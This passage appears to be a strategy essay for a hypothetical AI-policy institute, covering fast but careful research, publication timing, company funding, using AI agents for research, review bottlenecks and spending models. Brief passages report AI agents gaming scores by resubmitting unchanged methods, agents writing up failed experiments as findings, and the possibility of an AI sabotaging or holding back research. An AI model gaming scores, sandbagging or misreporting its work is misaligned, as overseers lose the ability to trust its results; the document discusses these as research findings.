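Building a team is slow too. The METR author thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a complicated trial, is a bigger obstacle to further trials than a shortage of money. A team that takes a year to assemble can then test several generations of AI. But a four-year study of how officials use one chatbot would be a poor use of researchers, since the company will probably withdraw the chatbot before they finish.

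Slow studies can publish findings before they end. Hong and colleagues measured progress at each stage of their tasks as well as final success, which gave them useful results even though hardly anyone finished the tasks. A long study of offices could similarly publish a short report after each round of visits.

### Whether emergency research can be sound

The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for COVID-19 in British hospitals, is strong evidence that researchers can be both quick and careful. Its organisers enrolled the first patient in March 2020, nine days after they drafted the protocol, and on 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) reports that 22.9% of the 2,104 patients in the dexamethasone group died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who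 had only usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. The drug did not help patients who needed no oxygen, and may have harmed them.

The organisers saved time on approvals and paperwork, and asked busy doctors and nurses for very little information about each patient. But they kept random assignment and recruited thousands of people. With 20 patients, they could not have detected a difference of 2.8 percentage points in the death rate, let alone found out which patients benefited.

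An AI institute can copy much of this. It can agree on a standard contract with reviewers before it needs them, get ethical approval for a series of studies at once, and prepare its data forms in advance. But the comparison fails in several ways.

RECOVERY had an outcome that was quick and easy to count. There is no large set of similar countries in which to count AI takeovers, so an institute has to study a proxy, such as whether inspectors notice a planted fault, and then argue that the proxy is relevant. Doctors had also used dexamethasone for decades, and the tablets they gave in July were the same as those in the trial, whereas an AI company can change its model between the experiment and the report.

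Doctors were also waiting for RECOVERY's result. They wanted their patients to live, and hospitals could give the drug the same day. But an AI company may have a financial reason to dispute an unwelcome result, and a regulator may lack the power to act on it. Faster work at the institute would then remove only part of the delay. The trial is strong evidence that researchers can answer a clear question in three months, but it helps little with questions that nobody yet knows how to test.

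### Working papers, journals and briefings

Publication delays do more harm when findings lose value quickly. Suppose a finding loses half its value every h months. If it is published D months after the researchers have the result, it keeps 0.5^(D/h) of its value. For a claim about what current models can do, h might be nine months, an invented but plausible figure. A working paper that appears after one month keeps 93% of the value. In the AIDS trials, papers took a median of 0.8 years from submission to publication, and a delay of that length would leave 48%. The full 2.2 years of writing up and publication would leave 13%. A finding about how offices worked in 2027 that loses half its value every ten years would keep 86% after the same 2.2 years.

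The institute should therefore publish claims about current AI in working papers first, and can send them to a journal afterwards. The RECOVERY trial's organisers, for example, announced the result in June, posted a full draft within a week, and published a first version in a journal in July. Journals remain worthwhile for work that will last, and doctoral students may need journal articles to get academic jobs.

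People who have to make a decision soon may not read any of these. A direct briefing works better if the researcher first asks when the decision is due and which options are still open. She can then bring two pages with her answer, how confident she is, and what evidence would change her mind. An author writing for METR observes that policymakers want a clear yes or no and that science rarely provides one. A researcher who gives in and says yes will find it hard to explain a different result next year. The institute should publish the full paper in the same week as the briefing, unless that would be dangerous, so that critics can see and correct its claims.

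Speed makes review more important, because fewer people will look at the work before somebody relies on it. Hong and colleagues show how much checking is possible without a journal. They registered the trial in advance, and registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups. After the trial ended, the team lowered the threshold for success on one task. This would normally look suspicious, but they disclosed the change in the paper and made it while they still didn't know who was in which group.

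The institute could pay two outside reviewers to read a working paper within a week, including at least one who is likely to disagree with it. A colleague who wasn't involved should rerun the calculations. The first page should list the models the paper covers and give a date after which readers shouldn't rely on it. Policy writers often leave these details out, so a reader in 2028 has to guess whether "leading models" means the models of 2026.

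### Findings that could do harm

Publishing some findings could help the people an institute is trying to stop. In the biology trial, an advisory board with experts in virology, biosecurity and national security approved publication after considering the risks. Convergence Analysis worried that detailed scenarios might reveal faster ways to build advanced AI or attract investors to it. It planned to publish general conclusions instead of technical details, and to keep sensitive work secure.

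The example institute faces both problems. A good paper on checks on power would explain how officials can currently delay an unlawful order, which might help someone who wants to remove those officials. Companies could use a study of what slows down automated AI research to remove those bottlenecks. Before the work begins, the director should decide who will review it for such risks, because researchers who have spent nine months on a paper are poor judges of whether to withhold it. She can publish the argument and give the sensitive details only to people who can act on them.

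If an institute keeps a result secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in it, and the institute could hide weak evidence by calling it dangerous. It should therefore at least disclose that it has withheld something, and let one qualified outsider read the whole paper.

### Independence from AI companies

Hazard review can bring companies back into decisions about publication. Two funders of the biology trial each had a representative on the board that approved the paper, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. The researchers report that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the advance registration would have made it hard to adjust the result. Still, the finding was convenient for the companies, and a sceptical reader will notice that funders were represented on the board. The institute could avoid this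 by choosing reviewers who have no connection to its funders.

Company funding raises similar doubts about benchmarks, but an institute can take a company's money and still give outsiders a way to check the results. OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20, which made it possible to look for signs of an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

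The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend more heavily on companies. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, describes an independent nonprofit with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in the form of computing power, model credits, special access and technical help. Relying on the companies may be fine for developing vaccines and detecting outbreaks, but it would be more awkward if the lab had to report that one of their models was dangerous.

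Refusing all contact with companies would also limit what an institute can learn. For example, the biology trial used models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), which outsiders don't ordinarily get. A workable rule is to accept access and data if the company agrees in writing that it can't veto publication, and to refuse its money for research on how governments should regulate it.

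### When a named date passes

An institute can also lose credibility through its own predictions. Many people read *AI 2027* as a firm forecast for that year, although it was intended as a weaker claim. If the example institute tells a minister that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 and it doesn't, the minister may ignore the institute's next paper, even the parts that don't depend on the date.

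The director can give her forecast as a probability, such as one in three by the end of 2031, and repeat it in the same form every time. She should also publish a short review of her old forecasts each year, with the misses first. A newspaper may still print the earliest year she mentions, but fair-minded readers will have some way to judge her.

Policy recommendations are less likely to be mistimed if they depend on an event instead of a year. A recommendation to require outside inspection by 2028 will look premature if AI has advanced little by then, and will come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2027. Requiring inspection before AI systems do most of a company's research makes sense in either case. However, somebody has to measure how much of the research AI systems do, and companies will argue about the measurement.

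### Methods and outlets for three questions

The director can now choose how to study a question from each of her three areas.

| Question | Method | First result (illustrative) | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should regulators require before a company automates its AI research? | A nearcast, then a comparison of rules across several futures | April 2027 | Working paper and briefings for regulators |
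| Which checks on power fail when AI does officials' work? | Scenario exercises with serving officials | September 2027 | Public report, with sensitive details in a restricted annex |
| How do offices work before AI changes them? | Fieldwork, with repeated visits to the same offices | October 2027 | Secure data archive and short public notes, then journal articles |

The regulators' question is the most urgent, so the policy writers can't spend nine months on one long paper. They could publish a first version after three months and update it twice a year. They also need a few forecasts of when companies will reach particular levels of automation, mainly to notice if events are moving faster than the paper assumes. The institute should fund this project without money from AI companies.

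The exercises that test checks on power need people who have refused or delayed an instruction. A retired permanent secretary, for example, may know which signatures matter and which are a formality. Each exercise takes a day, but persuading officials to attend could take months, so the invitations should go out in January. Officials may be braver in a game than at work, so the researchers should then compare the players' actions with real cases.

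The office fieldwork can remain slow. Funding from Anthropic would be less of a problem here than for the question about regulators, provided the company has no control over the data. The researchers should ask participants at the start for permission to analyze the data later, because they won't be able to ask someone who has left the job by 2031.

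## Using AI systems to do the institute's research

The example institute's plan has so far assumed that people do all of its research. AI systems can already do some of it, and if they do it well, the institute's 20 researchers could study more questions or finish sooner. A large productivity gain from AI would also strengthen the case for postponing questions that can wait. The director needs to know which kinds of research current systems do well, and how much of the time they save is spent checking their work.

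### What AI companies report

The largest claims come from AI companies describing their own research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of its research and development, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. On the Epoch AI scale it used, an AI system leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work.

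OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, and that the agents couldn't replace a corresponding number of researchers.

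People still direct the work at both companies, so neither has automated AI research. These figures also measure activity, which can rise without more discoveries. For example, agents might spend three days on an experiment that no manager would have paid a person to run. METR's inspection of Anthropic's internal data is better evidence that AI speeds up research there, but it may not apply to an institute that studies regulators and offices.

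### A test on unpublished questions

An outside test of open-ended research gave much less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model is receiving a different kind of data from the kind it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

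They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

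The agents failed at deciding what to do next. They tested good hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped those hypotheses too early, and wrote up the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the page limit. An AI reviewer, available to them throughout, rejected every draft and found many of the faults human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running the better experiment they needed.

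Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, and it discloses that some members doubt that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But both reviewers were confident in their scores, and the AI reviewer agreed with them. When the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, it saw most of the same failures. The result applies to models from mid-2026 and could soon be out of date.

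### A test with a score to improve

The same model did far better when it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten faults in small AI models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic, so this isn't an independent test, but they have published their code and benchmarks.

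Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. An agent proposed a way of training the model, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would therefore get 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one and ignoring the rest. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

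For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and with that many attempts some will score well by luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher, but the $4 excludes the computing needed for training.

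A smaller experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten faults, so it provides little evidence about whether AI could do the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

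The two studies are compatible. An agent can try 150 ideas and keep the one that works if there is a trustworthy way to score the results. Otherwise, it has to judge for itself whether an idea is promising, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly. Few of a policy institute's questions can be scored this way.

### Automating a procedure or automating research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a process that people have already designed. A team starts with a simple procedure, makes it more sophisticated, adds specialist knowledge, and gradually lets agents do larger parts while people steer and verify. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas and decides how to test them.

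At the example institute, using an AI system to transcribe interviews, remove names and sort the answers into agreed categories would be pipeline automation. Asking it what is worth finding out about offices would be research automation.

Hobbhahn thought that AI could already automate many safety pipelines, but was much more sceptical about automating research. He expected that to progress from well-defined 30-minute projects to four-hour projects, and then to loosely defined ones lasting a day and eventually months. The agents of 2026 can work for days on a well-defined problem, but they still fail at loosely defined ones.

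Hobbhahn gives several reasons to start now. AI companies will automate the work that makes AI more capable, so safety research will fall behind if people have to do all the safety work themselves. AI will become able to do different tasks at different times, and a team that waits until it can do everything loses years of help with the easier ones. However good the AI is, a company may also need months or years to improve its physical security or change its staff's habits. Hobbhahn expects AI as good as the best researchers to make nearly all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants it done, because a head start of a few months could matter a great deal if a period of three months to three years largely decides how AI turns out.

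The argument about habits applies to any institute. A researcher can learn to use a new model in an afternoon, but 20 people may need a year to agree on what to check and who is responsible for mistakes.

Hobbhahn also recommends preparing measures of success that are hard to game and a large stock of well-defined project proposals for future AI researchers. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the measures matter more. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, and agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to other tests. This may not hold for questions without a score, where the agents chose directions badly.

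### Judging the output or trusting the process

Somebody has to decide whether to believe the research an AI system produces. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two ways to do this. People can evaluate the output by reading the paper and checking its claims, or they can evaluate the process that produced it by looking at how the AI system was trained and how it behaves on other tasks. Most evaluation in practice uses both, as when an editor reads an article and also considers whether the reporter has been reliable.

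Judging the output directly can be too difficult for the available people. AI systems can help them, but Carlsmith finds it hard to see how such help would let average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory. Trusting the process instead depends on the system behaving as well when nobody can check its work as it does when people can.

Carlsmith then separates research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls number-go-up work, they check whether a measure improved, as Chen and colleagues did. In normal science, they ask whether the data fit the hypothesis, whether the mathematics is right and what the theory predicts. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political argument, has no experiments or proofs to check, so people have to think about it and see whether they agree. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement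 this way. A bad argument about how governments will treat AI in 2040, for example, may persuade people for years because no experiment will soon show that it is wrong.

Some alignment work is conceptual, such as deciding what would count as good evidence that a very capable system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. The errors would lead developers to believe wrongly that their next system was aligned, whereas they would know if they had found no solution.

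Adding reviewers helps less when errors are systematic. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a mistake 10% of the time. If they miss it independently, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one AI model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it close to 10% of the time.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He thinks people can safely automate a lot of experimental alignment research, then use that automated research to test better ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. An AI system that secretly pursued its own aims would make this harder, since it could sabotage research or hold back its best work. People would then need much stronger evidence before they trusted its results.

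In the interview with Wiblin, Ord warned about the ordinary use of AI. He finds the best models helpful, but expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others that a non-specialist can't detect. He compares their answers to persuasive essays, because the models have some picture of the user and produce what that user will find convincing. He also suspects that they have learned to avoid detectable mistakes partly by being vaguer. A policy writer who uses AI to learn about an unfamiliar area of law will therefore have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

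He adds that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding she would have gained by doing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin that give this some support. Among software developers learning a new programming library, using AI impaired conceptual understanding and the ability to read and debug code, without making the developers significantly faster on average. The loss probably matters most for the institute's six doctoral students, who have to learn enough to check AI work later.

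### How review becomes the bottleneck

At software companies, AI already writes code faster than people can check it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as before. AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues prefer a more conservative estimate of 1.46 times, but even that is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

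The number of changes across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company coped mostly by moving review to AI, so although people reviewed more changes in total, the share reviewed by a person fell.

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
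| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure would miss faults nobody had found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The same drop in the share of work that people review should worry a research institute more than a software company, because bad code often crashes, while a false sentence in a working paper can go unnoticed until a minister relies on it.

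Human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Gains can also shrink at every later stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more batches of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. More new apps appeared in online stores, but people's total use of new apps didn't increase.

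Demirer and colleagues attribute this to how poorly AI output substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. For a single stage in which AI output A and human effort H matter equally (my simplification), the formula is:

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Tripling A while H stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by no more than 26%. An institute can do better by moving people from drafting to checking, which also raises H.

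### If AI triples drafts and checking takes half the time

Suppose a policy writer used to spend all her time drafting and finished one paper in a given period. AI now lets her draft three times as fast, but she has to spend half her time checking. In the remaining half she drafts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 papers. Her net gain is 50%, but counting only drafting speed would put it at 200%.

More generally, let s be how many times faster she drafts, and let c be the time it takes to check one paper, as a fraction of the time it used to take to draft one. Each finished paper then takes 1/s + c of the old drafting time, so:

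Output = 1 / (1/s + c)

In the example, s is 3 and c is 1/3, which gives 1.5.

| Illustrative case | s | c | Papers per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, no checking | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The example | 3 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Drafting becomes twice as fast again | 6 | 1/3 | 2.0 |
| Checking becomes twice as fast instead | 3 | 1/6 | 2.0 |
| Drafting takes no time at all | Unlimited | 1/3 | 3.0 |

Some drafts will also fail the check. If the writer has to throw away one in three, she ends up with 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 good paper, the same as without AI. The comparison is slightly more favorable to AI if she was already spending a tenth of her time on checking. The share of her time spent drafting then falls from 90% to 50%, and her output before discarding any drafts rises by 67% instead of 50%.

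She could also get back to three papers by not checking, and that year's publication count wouldn't show any errors she missed. The software company moved some way in this direction when it accepted a larger share of changes without human review.

### Sorting tasks by how cheaply people can catch errors

The director should begin with tasks where mistakes are easy to find, even if AI would save more time elsewhere.

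| Task at the example institute (illustrative) | How somebody would find an error | First use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a paper's calculations | The numbers don't match | AI does it, and a researcher looks into any differences |
| Transcribing interviews | Compare a sample with the recordings | AI does it, and a researcher checks one in ten |
| Finding relevant laws and company policies | Open each document; omissions are harder to spot | AI and a researcher search separately |
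| Drafting a nearcast | Phone the regulators; some claims can't be checked for years | AI looks for missing facts and objections |
| Deciding which checks on power matter most | Perhaps nobody would | People decide, and AI argues against them |

Rerunning calculations is an especially safe first task to give AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. This doesn't show that they can judge whether a paper asked a sensible question.

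Privacy may rule out some uses that look easy. Officials who agree to an interview about how they delay instructions haven't agreed to let the institute send the recording to an AI company. The institute may need to run an open model on its own computers for this work, and should test that model separately.

### Testing AI on questions already answered

The institute can apply Kirgis and colleagues' method to its own finished papers, preferably before publishing them, so that the AI system can't find the answer online. A researcher gives the system the original question, the same documents and a realistic budget, and the paper's author marks the result. Because the author may prefer her own approach, an outside reviewer should also read the AI draft alongside a human one without knowing which is which.

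The director should test her reviewers too. Before a review, a colleague can plant ten realistic errors in an AI draft. If the reviewers find six of them, they probably find about 60% of the real errors. If they also find three real errors, the draft probably had about five, of which two remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic for the kind that Ord worries about.

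A few good results shouldn't reassure her much. If an AI system makes a serious mistake in 14% of transcripts, there is still about a 5% chance that 20 in a row will be clean. She also has to repeat the tests when the company changes the model, because the earlier results came from the old version.

### Setting a checking budget

Before anyone asks AI for a draft, the team should decide how many hours it will spend checking it. If unchecked drafts pile up, the team should stop producing them until it has caught up. For policy papers, spending half of working time on checking, as in the example, is a reasonable first guess, and the tests will show whether it is too high or too low. The team should set aside some of these hours for reviewers from outside the institute.

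Checking should also cover whether the authors understand their own paper. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI. Between them, they would need to thoroughly understand the study's design and how they carried it out, and be familiar with its findings. They wouldn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they failed, work that depends on the research would stop until they passed.

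The benefits of this proposal are untested, but a small version would take the institute little time. Before a paper goes out, one of its authors could spend half an hour answering a colleague's questions with her laptop closed. This would show whether she can explain the paper's reasoning, such as why it prefers licences to inspections, before a regulator asks her.

### Recording failures

A useful log of AI failures has one line for each, listing the task, the model, what went wrong, who noticed and how long it took to fix. Errors that readers report after publication are the most informative, because they got past every check. After six months the director can see which tasks need less checking and which she should take back from AI.

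She should record attempts as well as errors. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Researchers can do the same thing by accident if they ask an AI system to analyse interviews in 50 ways and report the most interesting result. They can easily adopt the precaution Chen and colleagues used, which was to make each agent describe its method in writing before it saw any results and not let it change the description afterwards.

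### Moving money from salaries to computing

AI may be cheap enough for the director to test thoroughly without giving up a staff position. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year. That was about 20 times as much as in July 2025, while the number of code changes per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Extra spending on AI therefore seems to have diminishing returns, at least when people still have to review the output.

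The earlier formula shows when she should go further. Six policy writers who each produce 1.5 papers per period produce nine in total. If one leaves and she spends the salary on computing, the other five must produce 1.8 each to keep the total at nine. If checking takes as long as before, they would have to draft at 4.5 times the old rate instead of 3. Alternatively, she could spend the money on outside reviewers and better verification tools. The writers could then keep drafting at the same speed if they spent a third less time checking each paper. This is probably the better purchase if the log shows that checking is slowing the team down.

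She should make such changes when people leave, and only for tasks that have passed the tests. Cutting trainee posts is riskier than it looks, because an intern can become someone who knows when the AI is wrong, and the institute will need several such people by 2031. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He works for the company that sells the model, but he may well be right about this year's tasks.

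## Dividing staff and money across time horizons, and reviewing the plan

The director of the example institute has chosen three subject areas and a method for each. She still has to decide how many of her 20 researchers to assign to each area, how much of their time to spend on training and recruitment, and how much money to keep in reserve. She also needs a way to notice when the plan no longer makes sense.

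### Producing results now or building capacity

Researchers produce results when they write papers or brief regulators. They can also build the institute's capacity to do more later by learning new skills, training recruits and earning the trust of officials, but this is worth doing only if there will be time to use that capacity.

Suppose everyone spends a tenth of 2027 on training and is then 5% more productive from 2028 until the plan ends in 2031. The director multiplies each year's output by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the middle of that year. On her averaged forecast, the training adds about 15% of a year's output and loses about 9%. On the fast forecast alone, it adds 8.5% and loses 8%. So a short course is worth taking on either forecast. But if the benefit doesn't begin until 2030, the gain on the averaged forecast falls to 7%, and she should skip the training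 unless the skills will still be useful after 2031.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the same choice for everyone who works on AI risk. In one version of the model, the community's stock of people, skills, knowledge and trust grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The community can "crunch", or use up some of this stock on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The best plan in this version is to crunch with 5–10% of capacity each year if the median date for AGI is 2030, and with at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

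These percentages don't mean that only one or two of the institute's 20 people should be writing papers, because a researcher who writes a paper is still there the following year and usually knows more. The low figures also depend on the assumed growth of 40% a year. An institute that can't grow nearly that fast gains less by waiting.

### How fast a funder should spend

In the main version of the model, a single funder controls all the money that the community has set aside for AI risk, and each year divides its spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is control over how companies build AGI, through personal connections or policy. Unspent money earns a return.

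If we leave out influence and several refinements, the model has three parts:

Yearly change in money = r × M − x

Yearly change in research = x^η

Chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R − R₀)))

M is the funder's money, r its rate of return, x its yearly spending and R its stock of research. The constants l and R₀ describe how hard the problem is. The funder chooses x for every year to maximise the chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive.

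Cook guessed that η is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending on research would produce only 23% more research. That is a reason to spread the money over many years. Funders also have a reason to wait, because savings earn a return, and a reason to spend now, because transformative AI may arrive early. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research raises it a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

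Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. The table gives rough averages for the years from 2022 to 2030. (For the hard cases, the article's figures differ slightly from place to place.)

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
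|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away. A funder that starts at the flat bottom of the curve with decades left can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part, but eight years is too short for that.

For a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending schedule was 39% better than spending 4% a year indefinitely if the median was 2030, and 15% better if the median was 2040. But the model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A later version drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. The best fixed rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best choice was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results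 came from few samples, but they are probably a better guide than any single cell in the table.

The calculation also reflects beliefs from October 2022, when the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040. The director's averaged forecast has a median of about 2037, which is ten years away in 2027. That is closer to the model's 2030 case, which was eight years away in 2022, than to its 2040 case, which was 18 years away. Current forecasts therefore point to faster spending, but someone would have to rerun the model to find out how much faster.

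The financial inputs are more outdated. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. They used this total to estimate that the community's money was growing by 21% a year. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives about 7%. In their tests, slower growth and a smaller budget each lowered the best spending rate, though with slower growth it was still higher than the community's actual rate.

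The model barely accounts for AI uplift, the effect of AI on safety research, which Cook and Corlouer expected to make little difference overall. But if AI systems make research a hundred times cheaper, money saved until then will buy far more of it, provided there is still time to use the results. A funder who expects this has a reason to save that the model doesn't fully capture.

### A simpler model that recommends less

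Dickens reached lower figures in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, philanthropists start with a fixed amount of capital and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know how much research is needed or when AGI will come. If AGI comes before they have funded enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone survives and the philanthropists can spend their remaining money on other good things.

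In Dickens's model, spending peaks at about 3% a year if the median date is 2050. If the median is 100 years away, spending is zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If the median is only ten years away, spending is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the rate in Dickens's never goes above 5%.

Much of the difference probably comes from how they value money left over after AGI. Dickens gives it some value, whereas Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. Dickens also gave it no value in an earlier draft, where the share spent each decade was much larger and sometimes everything was spent at once. An animal charity that expects to have plenty to do after transformative AI might prefer Dickens's current assumption. An institute that exists to prevent an AI takeover has little use for money afterwards,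 so it should lean towards the higher spending rates.

When a reader asked what the model implies for people instead of money, Dickens suggested treating recruitment as an investment that returns 20% a year. With a median date of 2050, the best plan under the model is then for everyone to recruit until 2050 and for nobody to do safety research before then. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly. No institute should follow this plan, because people who have never done research would be poor judges of whom to hire for it.

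### What a better forecast is worth

The director could spend another month on her forecast. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated what such work gains by comparing two views of AGI, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, and then became nearly certain of the earlier one, could improve its chance of success by about 40% by changing its spending. A change of mind in the other direction was worth about 20%. (The article is inconsistent about which mistake costs more, so the order shouldn't carry much weight.)

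The funder gained little or nothing by changing its schedule when its confidence in either view moved by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% made very little difference. So if the director already gives substantial weight to both early and late dates, another month of forecasting is unlikely to change her plan. Someone who is 95% sure of one date is less likely to do that forecasting but would benefit more from it.

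### From weights to staff

The director's scenario weights come from Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the important decisions about AI, with or without Levin's adjustment for leverage. To turn these weights into staff numbers, she needs to assume how quickly returns diminish as she adds people.

Let w be the weight on a period and n the number of people who work on it. With logarithmic returns, the value of their work is w × log n, so one more person adds about w/n. If w/n is higher for one period than for another, moving someone from the second to the first does more good. The best split therefore makes w/n equal across periods, so each period's share of the staff equals its share of the weight. With square-root returns, the value is w × √n and one more person adds about w/(2√n). Making this equal across periods gives staff numbers in proportion to the square of the weights.

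| Weights and returns, for 20 researchers | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 20 and 40%, logarithmic | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 15, 25, 20 and 40%, square-root | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 44, 24, 19 and 13%, logarithmic | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 44, 24, 19 and 13%, square-root | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

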